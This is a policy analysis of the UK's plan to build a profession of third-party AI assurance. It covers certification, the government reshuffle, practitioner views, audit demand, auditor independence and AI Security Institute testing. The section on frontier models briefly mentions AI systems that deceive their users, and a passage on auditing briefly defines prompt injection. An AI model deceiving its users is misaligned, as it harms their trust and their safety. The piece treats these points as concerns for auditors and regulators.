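A company that sells recruitment software can now pay BSI to examine how it manages AI risks and receive a certificate issued under UKAS accreditation. UKAS checks BSI against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers competence and impartiality in certifying any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. Neither the certification nor the accreditation requires anyone to establish whether the software treats men and women equally.

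On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB, a certification company, to certify individuals as lead auditors or lead implementers for ISO/IEC 42001. PECB (2026) describes itself as the first body in the world with such an accreditation for AI. The roadmap had said that no UKAS-accredited organisation offered a certificate in AI assurance, and this accreditation partly fills that gap. But the certificate covers the auditing of management systems, so the supermarket would learn little from it about whether Larch's statistician can design a bias test. The Consortium will have to decide whether such certificates count towards registration.

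Accreditation probably moved faster because the international standards already existed and certification bodies saw a product they could sell. In 2025, DSIT judged that too few standards existed for accreditation to do much good soon. That is still true for testing AI systems themselves, but the market for certifying how organisations manage AI was more ready than the roadmap implied.

### Who is in charge now?

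Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT in one of his first decisions. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, announced that the department would take over responsibility for AI strategy, AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. Two days later the government named Lord Vallance, a former science minister, as chair of a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Neither announcement mentioned the assurance programme, and Penketh wrote that BCS was "awaiting official confirmation" of where the Consortium would sit.

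Clarity was slow to arrive. In early August the MP Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee on science and technology, wrote to ministers for answers because, as Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, reported, the destinations of DSIT's teams remained unconfirmed. Three ministers set out the division in a letter of 8 September. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, found AI spread across several departments:

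| Part of government | Responsibilities that bear on AI assurance |
|---|---|
| Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | AI Taskforce, AI Security Institute, AI in the civil service |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | AI growth, investment and infrastructure |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Cyber security, digital skills, oversight of the tech sector |

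The ministers also admitted that a "small number of policy areas" still had no home.

The business department is the most likely owner of the assurance programme. It is responsible for AI growth, which had become DSIT's justification for the policy. UKAS's agreement with the government is now with that department. The government's keynote speaker at the launch of NPL's Centre was to be Catherine Page, the business department official who leads on AI adoption across the economy. This evidence is circumstantial, and there seems to be no public statement assigning the programme to the department.

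If the programme is now in the business department, it is no longer in the same department as the AI Security Institute. Joint work on testing highly capable systems, which is one of the Fund's stated purposes, would then involve two departments. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop makes a similar complaint about AI policy as a whole. Dunlop argues that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and digital strategy, and that three departments with wider briefs will find this harder.

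Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced both the Centre and the Consortium, is still responsible for AI. He has gained the right to attend Cabinet and now works across the Cabinet Office and the business department. But Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, who led the work on AI assurance inside government, has moved to Frontier Economics, the consultancy that produced the market estimates.

GOV.UK, the government's website, now labels the roadmap as published under the previous government. The site adds this label to older policy documents when a government changes, even if, as here, the same party stays in power. The label means that the roadmap may no longer reflect current policy. It does not mean that ministers have withdrawn the roadmap, since GOV.UK uses a separate notice for that, and it does not affect NPL's contract. It also does not commit Burnham's ministers to the roadmap's promises.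 The first test will probably come in mid-2027, when the Consortium's initial year ends and the government has to decide whether to extend it.

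## How was the roadmap received, and is a voluntary profession enough?

Much of the early praise for the roadmap came from organisations that would help to carry it out. BCS published its support on the day of the launch and said that its own recommendations "feature throughout" the roadmap. It argued that AI could keep growing in the public interest only if the people behind it met an agreed and visible standard of professionalism. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals when DSIT chose it to lead the Consortium, so DSIT knew which design for the profession BCS preferred. BCS would be an obvious candidate to run such a register and could gain members from it.

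BCS has since argued that the AI industry as a whole should professionalise. Its deputy president, Emma Logan, argued in a September speech in Scotland that professionalism would give people confidence that AI is safe to use (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

The trade body techUK welcomed the roadmap a day after its launch, in *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025). It liked that DSIT was building on existing methods, aligning with international standards and leaving room for different uses of AI, and it wanted the result to be "commercially viable". techUK is now a delivery partner for the roadmap. The companies it represents in the Consortium need assurance to be credible, but they would also have to pay for it and give assurers access to their systems.

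UKAS, another member of the Consortium, has a different stake. Any later move to accredit assurance firms would bring it work.

The support of these bodies matters because the plan could not go ahead without them, but it is limited evidence that the plan will work.

Some other commentators put more weight on enforcement or technical detail. The British Chambers of Commerce's essay collection, *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026), includes a chapter by Allison Gardner, the MP who chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, titled "Why assurance, auditing and governance must be central to AI leadership". In the same book, Chi Onwurah counts regulation and the capacity to enforce it, neither of which the roadmap offers, among the conditions for spreading the benefits of AI.

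The blogger wildandempty makes a more technical criticism in *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, calling for a shared catalogue of risks, with scales of severity and likelihood tied to real incidents. The risks include leaks of personal data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI system reads. Without such a catalogue, two registered auditors could examine the same system and disagree about which faults were serious, and a buyer could not compare their reports.

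### What practitioners wanted

The fullest independent study of the idea, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), appeared in July 2025, two months before the roadmap. Groves works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Winecoff and Bogen work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. Between November 2024 and February 2025, they interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, including auditors, people who test AI models, members of standards bodies, and people from firms that sell training and certificates.

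Groves and colleagues interviewed fifteen people, too few to represent an international field, and many of them had commercial interests in it. When asked who should certify assurance professionals, many suggested their own organisations. One interviewee, Adam Leon Smith, now sits in the Consortium as an independent expert.

The interviewees agreed that assurance needs technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, usually spread across a team, but they disagreed about what an audit is. Several people with experience in fields such as finance wanted to reserve the word for a formal check with defined relationships, set standards and consequences for failure. Others used it loosely because clients understood it. This disagreement complicates DSIT's suggestion that certification might begin with auditing.

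Nearly all of them thought some form of certification or accreditation would help, but they also saw how it could fail. A buyer who cannot judge an audit may be no better at judging the auditor's certificate. Experienced auditors with plenty of clients have little reason to get certified, and if they stay away, the certificate could become a sign of inexperience. BCS's register would face the same risk if it opened without the best-known people in the field.

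Some interviewees were also unimpressed by ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for which accreditation has moved fastest. One auditor said it was not really useful because a company could meet some of its criteria with either very little work or an enormous amount.

Interviewees expected regulation and market forces to be the main drivers of professionalisation, with practitioners' own ethics a distant third. Most were wary of relying on regulation while governments were moving away from it, so much would depend on the market. Groves and colleagues made seven recommendations, several of which resemble parts of the roadmap.

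| Recommendation in *Going pro?* | Nearest equivalent in the UK plan |
|---|---|
| Separate the skills that all assurers need from those for particular sectors and systems | A skills framework covering different assurance roles |
| Certify people through modular tracks | Left open, with auditing as a possible first specialism |
| Promote assurance skills through national programmes | DSIT would consider further investment once the skills framework was complete |
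| Write general standards and also tailored ones | A Consortium workstream on data standards, added in 2026 |
| Support assurance among organisations that deploy AI, for example with subsidies | Guidelines on sharing information, and possible pilots through the government's AI Adoption Hubs |
| Show clients how assurance serves both their business and accountability | A strong business case, based on AI adoption and growth |
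| Build professional norms and an ethical culture | A voluntary code of ethics |

The overlap doesn't prove influence, since DSIT had promised a roadmap in 2024. The two documents agree most on skills and ethics, which concern the people who supply assurance, and least on help for the organisations that would buy it. Groves and colleagues suggested grants or subsidies for small firms that use outside assurers, whereas DSIT planned to fund new methods and perhaps some trials of them.

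The Ada Lovelace Institute later became a founding member of the Consortium. It can press for the missing parts from inside, but it shares responsibility for the result. Groves and colleagues had also urged standards bodies to work with trade unions as well as civil society groups. The Consortium's core group includes no union. Recruitment software and similar systems will affect many of the people unions represent.

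### Who has to buy?

The roadmap could give Larch, the imaginary ten-person firm that tests recruitment software, better-trained staff and a respected code of ethics without bringing it any new customers. Groves and colleagues cite evidence from the DRCF that demand for third-party AI assurance has lagged behind supply. Two of their interviewees doubted that companies had enough reason to adopt assurance without regulation and legal liability. Another proposed making annual audits mandatory from 2027 and using the time until then to build up the industry. That interviewee argued that a company that expects an audit every year will keep its work in order all year.

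Supporters of a voluntary market reply that others besides governments can insist on an audit. Investors want to know whether a product is likely to fail, insurers need to price the risk, and procurement teams can refuse to buy without evidence. One interviewee worked for a multinational consultancy that had asked a supplier to get certified. Certification was hard work, but afterwards the supplier could also do business with the consultancy's competitors.

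ICAEW's *How assurance helps to support AI adoption* describes a similar case. MindBridge sells AI tools to a highly regulated market. Another company, Holistic AI, audits MindBridge's algorithms every year for privacy, explainability, robustness, resilience and bias. MindBridge's technology chief explained that some clients lacked the experience to understand what the tools were doing.

These are individual success stories, told by people with a stake in assurance. Finance is a better test, because one interviewee named banks among the sectors where auditors were finding the most work. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed the industry for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important.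 Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances.

About 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they were reporting on themselves. We also can't tell from the 81% figure how many lacked independent evidence, because a supplier's assurances could include an audit it had paid for, as MindBridge's would. Even so, banks have specialist risk teams and regulators who question them. If most of them rely on suppliers' assurances, a supermarket buying recruitment software is unlikely to be more demanding.

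Some customers may also lack the power to insist on an audit. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the survey, and a medium-sized bank cannot easily make one of them accept an auditor of the bank's choosing.

Public pressure may also be weak because people who think checks are compulsory have no reason to look for products that have passed one. Groves and colleagues cite a British poll in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already needed a certificate before they could be sold.

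Groves and colleagues use car safety to show what a market can achieve. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point seatbelt in 1959. The company waived its patent rights and ran crash tests that showed how well the belt worked, and other manufacturers adopted it. But the example supports regulation at least as well, because the law also covered people whom the evidence had not persuaded. British law required manufacturers to fit seatbelts from 1965 and drivers to wear them from 1983.

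Making audits compulsory also has drawbacks. One interviewee complained that the auditing requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, were so demanding that the "Big 4" accountancy and consulting firms had taken most of the work. A similar duty would increase spending on audits but could still put Larch out of business.

A duty can also be narrow. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This guarantees demand for audits of a few very large companies, but it would not affect a small vendor of recruitment software or the supermarket that buys from it. The UK could choose a different target, such as software that ranks job applicants, without requiring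 an audit of every chatbot.

The voluntary approach is likely to work best where a faulty system would cost the buyer money or get it into trouble with a regulator. Demand is then only partly voluntary, because other laws create the risk the buyer wants to avoid. The approach is weakest where the harm falls on somebody else. For example, an applicant rejected by biased software has no say in whether the supermarket hires Larch.

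### Access and independence

Even a legal duty to buy audits does not ensure that the audits are useful. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, which is Larch's line of work. The Ada Lovelace Institute examined the law in an earlier report, *Code & conduct*, and several interviewees in *Going pro?* cited the law as an example of what can go wrong.

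The law requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, the same comparison that the four-fifths rule uses. One interviewee pointed out that this measure of bias does not account for a system's overall accuracy. If the recruitment software ignored CVs and picked applicants at random, then with enough applicants, men and women would have nearly equal selection rates and the ratio would be close to 1. The software would look fair but be useless to the supermarket, and a better-qualified auditor would still get the same ratio.

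Interviewees disagreed about whether such a law is better than nothing. Some thought it made audits normal and could be improved later. Others feared that weak standards would make assurance a formality and damage the new profession's reputation. The UK avoided this problem by not prescribing a test, but its Consortium will face it if it has to define what a competent audit includes.

A separate difficulty is that an auditor may be paid by the organisation it reviews. Groves and colleagues define third-party assurance more strictly than DSIT does. They call an auditor a second party if it has a contract with the organisation under review and a third party only if it doesn't, though they admit that the line is often blurred in practice. On this definition, Larch would be a second party if the software vendor hired it, even though the two companies had separate owners and managers.

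If the supermarket hired Larch instead, Larch would have no contract with the vendor and less reason to please it, but the vendor could refuse to share its data or model. If the vendor hired Larch, it would probably share them, but it would also hope for a favourable report to show customers. A professional credential would not remove this trade-off between access and independence.

It could, however, give the auditor more to lose by yielding to pressure. Suppose Larch's managers press her to soften a finding because the vendor is threatening to leave. If the code of ethics forbids this and the register can expel her, she has a strong reason to refuse and can cite the code when she does. The code could also bar her from auditing work she helped prepare. Groves and colleagues give data cleaning before an audit as an example of a service that an auditor should keep separate from the audit.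 Several interviewees added that outside standards support independence, because an auditor who applies them can show that her conclusion is not just her own opinion.

Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they check, and their profession has survived, but it does not rely on a code alone. In the United States, for example, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under a voluntary British register, an expelled AI auditor could go on selling audits to anyone who didn't check the register. Groves and colleagues conclude that any certification scheme will need a way to deal with malpractice, and two interviewees wanted regulators to provide it. The rules on complaints and expulsion in the Consortium's forthcoming registration process will matter as much as the entry requirements.

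Auditors' access to vendors' systems is harder for a profession to solve, because its code binds only the auditors. A customer will get access written into the contract only if it cares about the audit and is important enough to the vendor, so access also depends on customer demand.

### The most capable models

A profession that starts with auditing is better suited to hiring tools and credit scoring than to frontier models. Groves and colleagues found that methods for auditing predictive systems were reasonably well established, but methods for generative AI were less developed, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers. Frontier models also raise concerns that bias auditors don't deal with, such as help with biological weapons or a system that deceives its users. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which can take actions on their own,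 were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. This is a guess from early 2025 or before, but if it is even roughly right, a registered auditor of recruitment software would need retraining to test an agent.

DSIT could reply that the government had already given this job to the AI Security Institute. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that the Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and most British organisations will never commission such a test themselves.

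The weakness of this division of labour became clear in September 2026. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked AI companies to keep new models from the Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The Institute, which depends on the companies' goodwill, regained access after 17 days.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who write in a personal capacity, want the Institute to rely less on early access and do more for Britain's assurance firms. Their plan begins with Inspect, the Institute's free, open-source software for evaluating AI models, which other countries' institutes and independent evaluators already use. If Inspect became the industry standard, new firms would not have to build their own tools, and British firms could recruit people who already knew the software. But firms using the same tool may also miss the same problems.

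The other half of the plan concerns procurement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect that some uses of AI, particularly in critical national infrastructure, will need "sovereign assurance" from domestic firms that meet a high standard. The Institute would help to set the requirements, and UKAS would certify the firms that met them (UKAS would probably call this accreditation). Public bodies would then have a list of approved suppliers, and the firms could also use their certification to win private customers.

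This deals with two gaps in the roadmap by adding a buyer and giving UKAS something to assess. Requirements for testing AI in the electricity grid, for example, would be much narrower and easier to write than general requirements for all assurance services.

A certified firm would still need the developer's permission to test a model, unless the public body buying it made testing a condition of the purchase. That condition could work with a developer that wants the contract, but the government would have less influence over one that could easily do without the sale.

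Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that their plan would require ministers to deliberately widen the Institute's remit, because it is a security research body. Inspect would need sustained government support. The Institute would also have to avoid overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset, so they do not want it to become a research funder as well.

They suggest that any shift away from testing models before release would free up capacity. But those tests give the government an early view of what new models can do, which makes the choice harder. Ministers would have to decide how much of this testing to give up to help firms that may not be able to replace it.
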